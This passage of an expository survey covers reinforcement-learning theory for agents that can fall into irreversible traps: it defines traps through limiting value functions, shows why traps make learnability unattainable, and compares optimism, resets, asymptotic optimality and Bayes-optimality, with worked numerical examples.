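# Bayes-optimality and learnability as requirements for reinforcement learning agents that can fall into traps

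## Agents in unknown environments and mistakes that cannot be undone

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies agents which choose actions, observe the results and try to collect as much numerical reward as possible over time. The agent usually starts out not knowing how its environment works, so it has to try actions to learn which ones bring reward. Most of the mathematical theory assumes that the agent can recover from a bad action, losing only a little reward before it does better. But some mistakes cannot be undone. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a crash by driving well later. Theorists call an action that does this kind of lasting damage a trap. The possibility of traps makes it hard to define a good learning agent,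 because an agent may meet a trap before it has had any chance to learn to recognise one.

### Actions, observations and beliefs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) models an agent interacting with an environment in time steps numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each step, the agent takes an action a, then receives an observation o and a reward r between 0 and 1. The history h is the record of everything so far. An environment is a function μ that assigns to each history and next action a probability distribution over observations and rewards. A policy is a function π that assigns to each history a probability distribution over actions. Together, π and μ determine the probability of any history, which is found by multiplying, across all its steps, the probability of each action under π by the probability under μ of the observation and reward that followed.

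The tutorial *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* uses the example of a bird in front of three levers (infra-Bayesianism is a newer theory for agents whose beliefs are imprecise). Each lever releases seeds with some fixed probability that the bird cannot see. The hidden mechanism is the environment, seeds or no seeds is the observation, and the reward is 1 for seeds and 0 for none. One possible policy is to step on each lever ten times, then keep using the one that released seeds most often.

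Often the agent can ignore most of the history, because its current observation contains everything relevant to what happens next. Such an environment is a Markov decision process, or MDP. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019), a paper on agents that can hand difficult decisions to an adviser, defines a finite MDP by five things: a finite set S of states, a finite set A of actions, an initial state, a transition rule T(t | s, a) for the probability of moving to state t after action a in state s, and a reward R(s) between 0 and 1 for each state. (Letting the reward depend on the action as well makes no real difference, since one can redefine the states to include the action.) The restriction to MDPs is milder than it looks, because any environment becomes an MDP if whole histories are treated as states, although it then has infinitely many states.

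A hypothesis class H and a prior ζ represent the agent's ignorance. H is the set of environments the agent considers possible, and ζ gives each environment μ in H a probability ζ(μ) before the agent has done anything. After each observation, the agent revises these probabilities by Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of that observation under the hypothesis, then rescales so that the total is 1. Suppose the bird thinks a lever delivers seeds either 8 times in 10 or 2 times in 10, and finds the two equally likely. One delivery of seeds raises the probability of the first hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.8. Trying the lever also risks little, since the bird can leave it alone next time if it disappoints.

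### Value, and why theorists let the discount factor approach 1

An interaction that never ends needs some way of adding up infinitely many rewards. The usual device is a discount factor γ, a number below 1, which gives a reward n steps ahead the weight γⁿ. These weights add up to 1/(1−γ), so multiplying the sum by 1−γ turns it into a weighted average that stays between 0 and 1. The value of a state s is the highest average that any policy can expect from there:

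V(s, γ) = (1−γ) · max over π of E[ Σ γⁿ rₙ ]

Here E stands for the expected value, and the sum runs over all steps n from 0 onwards. The action value Q is what the agent can still expect if it takes action a first and acts optimally ever after:

Q(s, a, γ) = (1−γ) · R(s) + γ · E[ V(t, γ) ], where t is the next state, distributed according to T(t | s, a)

Both quantities are defined for a single environment, and the "best policy" in their definitions is the best one for an agent that knows that environment. Without this knowledge, an agent may achieve much less than V.

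The discount factor sets how far ahead the agent looks. At γ = 0.99 the first 100 rewards carry 63% of the total weight. At 0.999 they carry about 10%, and at 0.99999 only 0.1%. Learning takes time, and a short-sighted agent collects most of its discounted reward before it has learned much, which is the reason for studying what happens as γ approaches 1. The tutorial gives the example of a famished bird that cares so much about the next few seeds that it chooses whichever lever looks best at the moment and may never find a better one. For a far-sighted agent, the weight of any fixed learning period shrinks towards zero, so its value depends on whether it ends up behaving well.

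V⁰(s) and Q⁰(s, a) denote the limits of V and Q as γ goes to 1. These limits always exist in a finite MDP, by a classical argument that Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) retrace in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs via the Blackwell Discount Factor*. If a policy looks only at the current state, its discounted reward solves a system of linear equations with γ among the coefficients, so it is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. Two such ratios either coincide or cross finitely often, and there are only finitely many policies of this sort. The ranking therefore stops changing once γ is close enough to 1, and one policy stays best from there on. Such a policy is called Blackwell-optimal, after David Blackwell, who proved in 1962 that every finite MDP has one. Near γ = 1 the value is then a single bounded ratio of polynomials, which has a limit. V⁰(s) is the best long-run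 average reward per step that the agent can expect when starting from s.

### The definition of a trap

Kosoy uses these limits to separate harmless actions from ruinous ones. For each state s, let

A⁰(s) = the set of actions a for which Q⁰(s, a) is as large as possible.

A trap is an action outside this set. In the formula for Q, the immediate reward is multiplied by 1−γ, which vanishes in the limit, so Q⁰(s, a) is the expected V⁰ of the next state. Whether an action is a trap therefore depends only on its possible next states and their probabilities. The introduction to the same paper uses "trap" for the bad state instead. Defining traps as actions is more convenient, because an action may lead to a bad state with a probability well below 1.

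The simplest example has two states. In s₁ the agent receives 1 per step for as long as it takes action a. If it takes action b, it moves permanently to s₂, where every action yields 0. Taking a forever earns the maximum, so V(s₁, γ) = 1 and Q(s₁, a, γ) = 1. Taking b earns only the current step's reward, so Q(s₁, b, γ) = 1−γ. As γ approaches 1, these Q-values tend to 1 and 0, so a is the only member of A⁰(s₁) and b is a trap. In s₂ both actions are worth 0, so neither is a trap.

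An agent that knows this environment always takes a, so it receives all the available reward and is in no danger. The danger arises when an agent cannot rule out a second environment where the two actions are swapped.

Older work on MDPs covers the same idea under the name *multichain* MDPs, in which some behaviour can confine the agent to one of several separate regions. *Faster Fixed-Point Methods for Multichain MDPs* (2025) describes the optimal solution of such a problem as having two parts. The agent must steer towards the best recurrent class (a set of states it will keep revisiting and never leave), and it must act well once inside. Falling into a trap is a mistake in the steering, so an agent that avoids every trap can still do badly by acting poorly inside the class. The bird, for example, faces no traps, because all three levers remain available whatever it does. But a bird that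 steps on levers at random for ever will always get less reward than one that has found the best lever, unless all three give the same reward.

### Hard cases

Irreversibility alone does not make a trap. If we add to the two-state example an action c that takes the agent permanently to a third state, also with a reward of 1 per step, the agent can never return but has lost nothing. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for agents that nobody resets after a failure, classifies a state as irreversible if no sequence of actions leads back to the starting conditions, whatever the state's reward. This is reasonable to measure, but it depends heavily on how finely one describes the states. If each state is a whole history, the agent never returns to an earlier state, so every step is irreversible. A definition based on value avoids this problem because it compares only the rewards the agent can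 still obtain.

A mistake can also lose a lot of reward without being a trap. Suppose action d breaks the machine, so that the agent spends 1,000 steps on repairs without reward and then returns to s₁. It can then attain everything it could before, and the weight of any finite delay disappears as γ approaches 1. By the same reasoning, an MDP in which the agent can get from every state to every other contains no traps. The table gives Q for the four actions at three discount factors and in the limit.

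| Action in s₁ | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | γ = 0.99999 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: stay, at 1 per step | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b: move for good to a state that pays 0 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0 |
| c: move for good to a state that pays 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| d: 1,000 unpaid steps, then back to s₁ | 0.010 | 0.368 | 0.990 | 1 |

At γ = 0.99, an agent looks only about a hundred steps ahead, so a breakdown that is repaired after a thousand steps is practically the same as a permanent one. For any fixed γ, whether an action is a trap is therefore a matter of degree. It is natural to call an action a trap if it loses a large fraction of the value, but the threshold for "large" is a choice.

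That looser reading is also necessary. Suppose the world will end whatever the agent does, as in the heat death of the universe, and the reward is 0 from then on. Every course of action then has a long-run average reward of 0, so all actions tie for the maximum and belong to A⁰. None is a trap, not even one that ends the world immediately. This conclusion follows from the definition but is useless. A fixed discount factor avoids the problem. If the end is a million steps away and γ = 0.9999, an agent that earns 1 per step until then has a value of almost exactly 1, while ending the world now leaves it with 0.0001. The limit is a convenience for proving theorems, much as computer scientists study how an algorithm's running time grows for very large inputs before asking how long it takes on the inputs they have.

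Chance adds another complication. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, describe a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery, minus 1 point for each time step. The direct route takes 10 time steps but passes through a crowd, where there is a 1% chance per trip that someone destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 time steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the safe one 80. To apply the definition, we treat each trip as one step and divide the points by 100. Always taking the safe route is then worth 0.8 at any γ. Taking the direct route once and the safe route from then on is worth 0.891(1−γ) + 0.792γ. This is more than 0.8 as long as γ is below about 0.92, which corresponds to a robot that looks roughly a dozen trips ahead. For a robot that looks further ahead, going through the crowd is a mistake, and as γ approaches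 1, the value of doing so once approaches 0.792, compared with 0.8 for staying on the safe route. So the direct route is a trap, although a single crossing lowers the robot's expected long-run value by only 1% and will probably do no harm.

The danger grows with repetition. A robot that always goes through the crowd has a 37% chance of surviving 100 trips and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500. In general, *REVERSAL-BENCH* says, if the risk of an irreversible failure at step t is εₜ, the chance of having avoided one so far is (1−ε₀)(1−ε₁)(1−ε₂) and so on. It concludes that an agent without resets must eventually fail wherever it cannot avoid such hazards completely, but this is not true if the risks fall fast enough. With risks of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of all agents survive forever. A constant risk eventually leads to failure, but an agent that learns may be able to reduce its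 risk.

When traps are defined by expected reward, the cautious option can count as a trap, which may seem odd. Suppose an agent chooses once between a certain reward of 0.4 per step forever and a fair coin toss that gives either 1 per step forever or 0 per step forever. The toss is worth 0.5 per step on average, so the certain 0.4 is the trap. Anyone who finds this unacceptable is objecting to expected reward as a measure of success, and would have to change that measure before changing the definition of a trap.

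### What to ask of the agent

Two concerns drew theorists' attention to traps. The first is long-term planning. An agent can eventually do well by trying things and keeping what works if it can repair every mistake. Otherwise, it has to think through the distant consequences of an action before taking it, and a theory that leaves out traps explains little about how it should do that.

The second is that some dangers allow no practice run. Kosoy mentions controlling a spaceship, surgery and rescue work, when no simulation reproduces every detail of the real task. In AI safety, an attack on the user, corruption of the reward signal and a harmful change to the agent's own program can all be traps. Yet according to Plaut and colleagues, nearly all of learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that agents can recover from any error. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), which sets out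 Kosoy's programme for a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, objects that this assumption is plainly false in a world where agents can fall off cliffs.

The agent also cannot simply explore until it knows enough. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that to eventually behave optimally in fully general environments, an agent must at some point try every finite sequence of actions, including those it cannot recover from. But an agent that refuses to explore may never discover better ways to act.

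Learnability and Bayes-optimality are two possible requirements for an agent that cannot know in advance where the traps are. Learnability means that the agent's regret goes to 0 as γ goes to 1 in every environment of the hypothesis class, where regret is the gap between what the best policy for the actual environment would earn and what the agent earns. Bayes-optimality means that the agent's expected reward is as high as possible when the environment is drawn at random from the agent's prior.

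## Learnability, and why traps make it unattainable

### One family of policies for every environment

The regret of a policy π in an environment μ, at discount factor γ, is

Reg(π, μ, γ) = V(μ, γ) − V(π, μ, γ)

where V(μ, γ) is the value of μ at its starting point and V(π, μ, γ) is the discounted average reward that π can expect there.

A hypothesis class H is learnable if there is a family of policies π_γ, one for each discount factor, such that

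for every μ in H: Reg(π_γ, μ, γ) → 0 as γ → 1

The explainer *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives the definition in this form, with losses in place of rewards. A single family of policies must do well in every environment of the class. If the family could differ between environments, every class would be learnable, because one could choose the best policies for each environment. For the same reason, a class with only one environment is learnable however many traps it contains, because an agent that considers no other environment possible already knows where the traps are. A class becomes hard to learn when its environments require different behaviour before the agent can tell them apart.

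The policy may depend on γ, so a designer can make the agent explore more when it looks further ahead. Suppose the bird has two levers, which deliver seeds with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5, and does not know which is which. If it tries each lever ten times and then sticks with the one that did better, it settles on the worse lever about a third of the time, and its regret stays near 0.03 as γ approaches 1. A better family of policies tries each lever 1/√(1−γ) times. At γ = 0.9999 that is 100 tries each, which take up 2% of the total weight and leave an 8% chance of a wrong choice, so the regret is below 0.01. At γ = 0.999999 the regret is about 0.0001.

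The regret need not fall equally fast in every environment, so some infinite classes are learnable. According to the same explainer, a countable class is learnable if every finite part of it is. The proof uses policies that learn the first n environments in a list of the whole class, with n growing slowly enough as γ approaches 1. However, even a class of two environments can be unlearnable.

### The two buttons

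An agent's first action is to press one of two buttons, A or B. In environment X, A leads to Heaven, where the reward is always 1, and B leads to Hell, where it is always 0. In environment Y, the buttons are swapped. No later action can change the reward. Marcus Hutter calls this example HeavenHell in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*.

Let p be the probability that the agent presses A. The agent has observed nothing yet, so p is the same in both environments. In X its expected reward is p and the best policy gets 1, so its regret is 1−p. In Y its regret is p. The two regrets add up to 1, so the larger is at least 1/2. For example, always pressing A gives regrets of 0 and 1, and tossing a fair coin gives 1/2 in both. Choosing a different p for each γ does not help, because one regret is still at least 1/2 at every γ. The class containing X and Y is therefore not learnable, although each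 environment is learnable on its own.

The bird can also choose wrongly, but it can go back to the other lever. Here the only action that tells the agent anything is the one it cannot take back. (If it could inspect the wiring first, the class would be learnable in spite of its traps.)

If we add a button C that gives a reward of 0.6 per step forever in both environments, an agent that presses C has a regret of 0.4 in each. This is lower than the coin toss's worst-case regret, and no policy has a lower worst-case regret. But the regret still does not go to 0, so the class remains unlearnable. Learnability is all or nothing, so when a class is unlearnable, the criterion gives no reason to prefer C to a coin toss.

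The difficulty also arises outside toy problems. Plaut and colleagues point out that an untried action might lead to paradise or to disaster, so the agent can neither neglect it nor risk it. Any class of environments that leaves both possibilities open, with no safe way to tell which holds, contains a version of the two buttons. *Online Resource Allocation with an Endogenous Markov State* (2026) reaches a similar result in an applied setting. It constructs two instances of an allocation problem and shows that any policy without information about which instance it is in must, in one of them, lose a total reward of at least a positive constant times T−1 over T steps. The average loss per step therefore does not shrink to zero as T grows.

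### Environments in which the agent can always go back

The usual response is to assume that the agent can recover from any error. One way is to consider only communicating MDPs. *Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity and Oracle Inequalities for Average-Reward RL* (2025) defines these as MDPs in which, for any two states, some policy gets from one to the other with probability 1. The diameter D is the largest expected number of steps needed to get from one state to another, using the fastest policy for each pair.

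These results usually drop the discount factor and count the total reward lost over T steps, so T replaces 1/(1−γ). Regret is sublinear if this total grows more slowly than T, so that the average loss per step goes to 0. For an MDP with S states and A actions, Jaksch and colleagues proved in 2010 that the UCRL2 algorithm loses at most about D·S·√(A·T), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2020) lowers this to about √(D·Γ·S·A·T) for a refined version, where Γ is the largest number of states that can follow any one action. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) cites a lower bound of order √(D·S·A·T), so some growth with D is unavoidable.

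The diameter shows how restrictive the assumption is. Suppose that Hell has an exit, so that on each step the agent has a 1 in n chance of returning to the two buttons, and that the agent can also leave Heaven. Every state is now reachable from every other, and D is about n. An agent that presses the wrong button loses about n steps and learns to avoid it, which matters little if n is 10. If n is a billion, the MDP is still communicating, but the exit is of little use to an agent with a much shorter life. The original UCRL2 bound is weaker still, because it has to hold for every MDP of the same size and diameter. With three states, two actions and n = 1,000, it falls below the trivial bound T only after about 18 million steps. A trap is the limiting case, in which D is infinite and the bound is vacuous for every T.

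Later work measures the difficulty by reward instead of travel time. *REGAL* (2012) replaced the diameter with a smaller quantity, the span, which is the largest difference in total future reward between any two starting states. It also covered weakly communicating MDPs, which may contain states that the agent eventually leaves for good whatever it does. These MDPs still have no traps, because the best long-run average reward is the same from every state.

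Even then, an algorithm can lose reward because it does not know the span in advance. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (2026) describes a pair of MDPs that resembles a milder version of the two buttons. In the first, a region that gives a reward of 1 per step lies beyond a long delay, which makes the span a large number B. In the second, the span is only 1/2. An algorithm that does not know the span in advance and loses less than T/2 in the first MDP must lose at least on the order of B in the second. If B is finite, an agent that runs for long enough can make up for this loss, but no amount of time makes up for the loss from a trap.

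### Optimism under uncertainty

*Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) describes how optimistic algorithms such as UCRL2 explore. Such an algorithm keeps a range of values that are plausible given its observations for every reward and transition probability. Among all the MDPs that fit these ranges, it picks the one with the highest attainable reward and follows the best policy for it. It assumes that states it has never visited give the maximum reward and that transitions to them are as likely as the data permit.

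This reasoning is sound when mistakes do little harm. If the optimistic guess is right, the agent collects a high reward. If it is wrong, the agent gets less reward than it expected, the range narrows, and the agent eventually stops making the same mistake. But learning from a wrong guess helps only if the agent gets another chance to use what it has learned.

Suppose an agent can get a reward of 0.9 per step indefinitely and has 20 untried actions. Each action always has the same effect, so one try is enough to learn it. Eighteen of them waste a single step, one gives a reward of 1 per step forever, and one leads to Hell. An optimistic agent treats every untried action as if it gave 1, so it tries them in some arbitrary order until it finds the one that does. In half of the possible orders, it reaches Hell first. For γ near 1, its expected reward averaged over all orders is therefore about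 0.5, while an agent that never explores gets 0.9. If no action gave 1, the optimistic agent would keep trying actions until it reached Hell. It considers only the best possible outcome of each action, so it ignores the risk of losing 0.9 when it explores for a gain of 0.1.

The agent that never explores does not learn the class either, because it has a regret of 0.1 in every environment where one of the actions gives a reward of 1. But this loss is much smaller, and explaining why never exploring is preferable requires weighing the possible gain from exploring against the possible harm.

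Optimism can also fail in environments that pose no danger to the agent. If the description of the problem includes states that the agent cannot reach, UCRL keeps trying to reach them because its optimistic estimates assign them high reward, and its regret grows in proportion to T. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric fixed this with TUCRL, an algorithm that treats a transition as impossible once it has tried the relevant action often enough without observing that transition. They present TUCRL as a method for any finite MDP, but they also assume that the agent can return to its starting state from every state it can reach, which rules out traps.

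### Resets

Another way to make errors recoverable is to divide the agent's life into episodes and return it to the starting state after each one. If the environment with the two buttons resets every 100 steps, an agent that lands in Hell stays there only until the episode ends, then presses the other button in the next one. After 1,000 episodes, it has lost at most a thousandth of the available reward.

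This is realistic for board games and simulators, which are easy to restart. Elsewhere, someone has to undo the damage. Experiments in *REVERSAL-BENCH* show how much an agent's success can depend on this help. In one, agents learned to move objects around a table with a simulated robot arm, while the experimenters placed the targets closer and closer to the edge. The share of test runs that ended with the object permanently out of reach rose from 10% to 95% among agents trained without resets, but stayed at zero among agents trained with them. Agents with resets can learn from knocking objects off the table because each reset puts the objects back.

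The experimenters also fitted a shelf below the edge of the table, within the arm's reach. Objects fell off the table just as often, but none counted as lost. The second result follows from the definition of a loss, but it shows that the agents' clumsiness had mattered only because nothing could bring the objects back.

### Judging the agent from where it has ended up

The remaining option leaves the environment as it is and changes the standard. Instead of asking how well the agent could have done from the beginning, one can ask how well it does compared with the best it could still do. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, made this precise. The discount factor now stays fixed while time runs on. Let hₜ be the agent's history up to step t, and let V*(hₜ) and Vᵖ(hₜ) be the future reward that the best policy and the agent's own policy can expect from that point.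 The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class,

V*(hₜ) − Vᵖ(hₜ) → 0 as t → ∞

An agent is weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap between its value and the optimal value goes to 0 on average over time. Such an agent may keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as the fraction of time it spends on them goes to 0.

Both terms start from the history the agent itself has produced. In Hell V* is 0, so the gap is 0 and the agent counts as optimal. In the two-button problem, every policy counts as optimal from the second step on. Since every policy there is asymptotically optimal and none meets the plain regret criterion, neither criterion helps in choosing a policy. Lattimore and Hutter point this out and consider it an apparently unavoidable consequence of learning in environments that do not let the agent return.

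The standard is still hard to meet if the class is large. For the class of all deterministic computable environments, Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal under any computable discounting. Their proof uses an environment where the action *up* gives a reward of 1/2 and *down* gives 0. A strongly asymptotically optimal policy must at some point stop choosing *down* many times in a row. But in another environment, identical up to that point, a long enough run of *down* makes a reward of 1 available forever, and the policy never finds it.

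A randomized policy can avoid this dilemma. If it explores with probability 1/t at step t, it explores infinitely often even though the probability goes to 0. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) uses randomness to construct the first agent with the strong property in all computable environments, including random ones, as long as the agent does not become ever more far-sighted. The agent explores more when it expects to learn more.

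A simpler method is Thompson sampling, also called posterior sampling. The agent repeatedly draws an environment from its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, the number of steps that contains nearly all of the discount weight. With γ = 0.99, about 460 steps contain 99% of it. Leike and colleagues proved that for any countable class containing the true environment, the expected gap between V* and Vᵖ goes to 0, which is called asymptotic optimality "in mean". The environments need not be MDPs, and they may contain traps.

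*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives an intuition for the proof. The agent does well if it draws an environment whose best policy also works well in the true one. If it draws an environment that predicts more reward than the true one gives, it earns less than predicted and stops believing in that environment. Whenever the agent follows a good policy and earns more than an environment predicted, it believes less in that environment.

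Faced with the two buttons, and thinking X and Y equally likely, a Thompson sampler draws one of them, presses the button that would be right for it, and goes to Hell half the time. The theorem holds all the same. To get from this result to sublinear regret, Leike and colleagues need a further condition, which they call recoverability:

the largest difference, over all policies π, between E[V*(hₜ)] after following the best policy up to step t and E[V*(hₜ)] after following π up to step t must go to 0 as t → ∞

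An environment is recoverable if an agent that behaves as badly as possible until step t and then switches to the best policy loses almost nothing from then on, compared with one that behaved well throughout. The two-button environments violate this as badly as possible, because the loss stays at 1 forever. If the environment is recoverable and the discounting meets some mild conditions, any policy that is asymptotically optimal in mean has sublinear regret. Every countable class of recoverable environments is therefore learnable.

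With a fixed γ, recoverability is a very strong condition. At γ = 0.99, the breakdown that takes 1,000 steps to repair removes practically all the remaining value, whether it happens at the start or after a million steps. Leike and colleagues therefore also consider discounting with weights such as e^(−√t)/√t, under which the agent looks further ahead as time passes. The same breakdown then removes 99% of the remaining value at step 10,000, 39% at step 1 million, and 5% at step 100 million. Such discounting serves the same purpose as letting γ approach 1.

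### Why an agent that keeps exploring comes to grief

Asymptotic optimality not only overlooks traps but requires an agent to explore every one, because there might be treasure inside. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues make this observation in *On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality*, a shorter account of the same work. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) turned it into a theorem about agents that are asymptotically optimal in all computable environments.

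The theorem applies to any event, such as the agent being destroyed. An event is accessible infinitely often if some recognisable situation keeps recurring, and a fixed course of action from that situation would cause the event within k steps with probability at least ε > 0. Otherwise, the event has become inaccessible. The theorem assumes "No Heaven", meaning that the agent's value in the true environment does not approach its maximum of 1. Under this assumption, if the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then with probability 1 every event either happens or becomes inaccessible.

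The proof first shows that the agent must try everything infinitely often. Suppose a robot often passes a cliff but only ever walks towards the edge nine times. Some computable environment matches the true one exactly until the tenth attempt and then pays the maximum reward forever. The robot never makes a tenth attempt, so its experience is the same in both environments. But in the second environment, a tenth attempt would be worth 1 every time the robot passes the cliff, and the robot earns less. The gap does not close, so the robot is not asymptotically optimal in that environment, which contradicts the assumption. The same reasoning applies to every later attempt.

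If each attempt destroys the robot with probability at least ε, repeating the attempt enough times will eventually destroy it. The robot can survive only if it stops trying at some point, which asymptotic optimality rules out. The only other possibility is that the cliff becomes permanently unreachable. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, since an agent in the real world that has no means of destroying itself must have lost most of its abilities. The word would not suit a chess program, which never had such means.

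A similar result holds for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, except that every event either happens or stops being regularly accessible. An event is regularly accessible if the situations in which it is accessible take up a lasting share of the agent's time.

The No Heaven assumption excludes environments where the agent eventually gets nearly the maximum reward for nearly all of its horizon, forever. Such an agent can stop exploring, because nothing it has not tried could be noticeably better. The agent that pressed the right button is an example. The assumption still allows occasional maximal rewards, even infinitely many. Cohen and colleagues remark that protecting an agent by permanently giving it the maximum reward would amount to freezing its policy. They add that the known asymptotically optimal agents, including Thompson sampling, keep trying everything even where a heaven is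 available.

The theorem depends more heavily on the size of the environment class. The robot has to keep approaching the cliff because it cannot rule out that the tenth attempt, or the ten-thousandth, opens the gates of Heaven. An agent with a narrower class could rule this out and stay away. One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether jumping from high enough up would make it possible to fly. The author never tried it, but an agent would have to in order to be asymptotically optimal in all computable environments.

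The theorem also doesn't specify when the agent will fall into a trap. Suppose an agent takes a dangerous action with probability 1/t at step t, and the action is fatal one time in ten. Its chance of being alive is still about 24% after a million steps and 6% after a trillion. This does little to defend asymptotic optimality, which also doesn't specify when the agent will start to behave well. An agent can waste any finite number of steps and still satisfy the definition.

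Cohen and colleagues conclude that research on safe exploration needs a different goal. Sublinear regret was already unattainable in environments with traps, and they showed that even a much weaker requirement, which ignores all past mistakes, leads the agent to ruin. They propose requiring only that an agent eventually do as well as a mentor who explores on its behalf.

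## Bayes-optimality, and what it fails to guarantee

### The best policy on average

No policy does well in both of the two-button environments, but one can still ask which policy does best on average. Suppose someone draws an environment μ from the agent's prior ζ and puts the agent in it without revealing which one it is. For the agent, this whole procedure amounts to a single environment, the mixture ζ*. After a history h and an action a, the mixture gives the next observation and reward, written together as e, the probability

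ζ*(e | h, a) = Σ ζ(μ | h) · μ(e | h, a)

The sum runs over all hypotheses μ, and ζ(μ | h) is the probability that Bayes' rule gives to μ after h. A policy's expected reward in the mixture is the average of what it can expect under each hypothesis:

V(π, ζ*, γ) = Σ ζ(μ) · V(π, μ, γ)

A policy is Bayes-optimal if no other policy has a higher average.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that a Bayes-optimal policy exists if there are finitely many actions and observations, rewards are bounded, and the discount weights have a finite sum. Two policies that agree for the first k steps differ in value by at most γᵏ. There are only finitely many plans for those k steps, so the best of them comes within γᵏ of the maximum value, and letting k grow leads to a policy that attains it. This argument holds even when there are traps, because a Bayes-optimal policy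 only has to be the best of the available policies, whereas regret is measured against an agent that knew the environment from the start.

A Bayes-optimal agent also needs no separate rule for exploring. Its action value has the same form as before, but with histories in place of states:

Q(h, a) = (1−γ) · E[r] + γ · E[V(h′)]

Here h′ is the history after the agent has taken action a and seen the result, and V(h′) is the most it can expect given what it knows by then. The sum accounts for both the benefit of learning and the risk of traps, because V(h′) is higher on average if the action is likely to teach the agent something that improves its later choices, and lower if the action may lead to Hell.

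In the earlier example, an agent can secure 0.9 per step and has 20 untried actions. An optimist explores them and gets about 0.5 on average. A Bayes-optimal agent with accurate beliefs about those actions does not try them. If its secure reward were only 0.4, it would explore despite the even chance of ending up in Hell.

### A test before pressing

Suppose the agent facing the two buttons can first run a test, which takes 10 steps without reward and then identifies the right button with probability 0.9. The agent thinks X and Y are equally likely, so pressing a button at once is worth 0.5. Testing first delays the reward by 10 steps but raises the chance of Heaven to 0.9, so it is worth 0.9 · γ¹⁰. At γ = 0.99 this is about 0.81, and the agent tests. At γ = 0.9 it is about 0.31, and the agent presses a button at once. The two options are equally good at γ ≈ 0.943, which corresponds to a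 planning horizon of about 17 steps.

If the agent can repeat the test and the results are independent, it also has to decide when to stop. A second test is useless on its own, because if it agrees with the first, the agent presses the button it would have pressed anyway, and if it disagrees, the agent is back to even odds. Repeating the test makes sense only if the agent is willing to continue until one button is two results ahead. This takes 2.4 tests on average, and the agent then presses the right button 98.8% of the time.

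| γ | Press at once | Test once | Test until one button is two ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

The Bayes-optimal policy has the highest number in each row. As γ approaches 1, the agent can run more and more tests without losing much reward, and its regret goes to 0, so the class is learnable. If the agent can run the test only once, a tenth of all agents end up in Hell however far-sighted they are, and the class is unlearnable. Learnability then gives no reason to run the test, though a Bayes-optimal agent would still run it. In the version without a test but with a third button that gives 0.6 forever, a Bayes-optimal agent chooses that button over a coin toss.

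### An agent that never lifts its arm

A policy can be the best on average and still do badly in the agent's actual environment. In a 2018 online discussion, Kosoy gave the example of an agent that finds it plausible that lifting its left arm will send it to Hell. It never lifts the arm, so it never learns otherwise. Kosoy called this "Bayesian paranoia".

Suppose that staying still gives 0.5 per step forever. Lifting the arm gives 0.6 per step forever if it is safe, but the prior assigns a probability of 0.2 to it leading to Hell. Lifting is then worth 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, slightly less than 0.5, so the agent stays still. While it does so, both hypotheses predict the same observations, so Bayes' rule leaves the probability of Hell at 0.2 forever. If lifting was in fact safe, the agent has a regret of 0.1 at every γ. Patience doesn't help this agent as it helped the agent with the test, because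 the only way to find out whether lifting is safe is to take the risk.

Whether this is a mistake depends on where the 0.2 came from. If lifting an arm really were fatal in a fifth of the worlds where such agents live, staying still would be the right choice, because avoiding Hell in those worlds is worth losing 0.1 per step in the others. But if nobody has any grounds for the figure, the agent gives up a fifth of its present reward for the rest of its life without good reason.

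Kosoy worries that even a reasonable prior could give such a strange hypothesis this much weight, because "lifting the left arm leads to Hell" is rather simple, and priors that favour simplicity give simple hypotheses substantial probability. But "lifting the left arm leads to Heaven" is just as simple. If each has a probability of 0.2 and lifting gives 0.6 otherwise, then lifting is worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.56, and the agent lifts its arm. Paranoia requires a prior that gives more weight to Hell than to Heaven, at least for the actions the agent has not tried, and some priors that favour simplicity do this.

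### Priors that enforce any behaviour

The best-known Bayes-optimal agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000 as a model of ideal intelligence. Its hypothesis class contains every computable environment. In the standard version, the prior gives an environment μ the weight 2^−K(μ), where K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. Every computable environment therefore has a positive weight, and each extra bit of description halves that weight. Theorists call a prior over this class universal if it gives every environment a positive weight.

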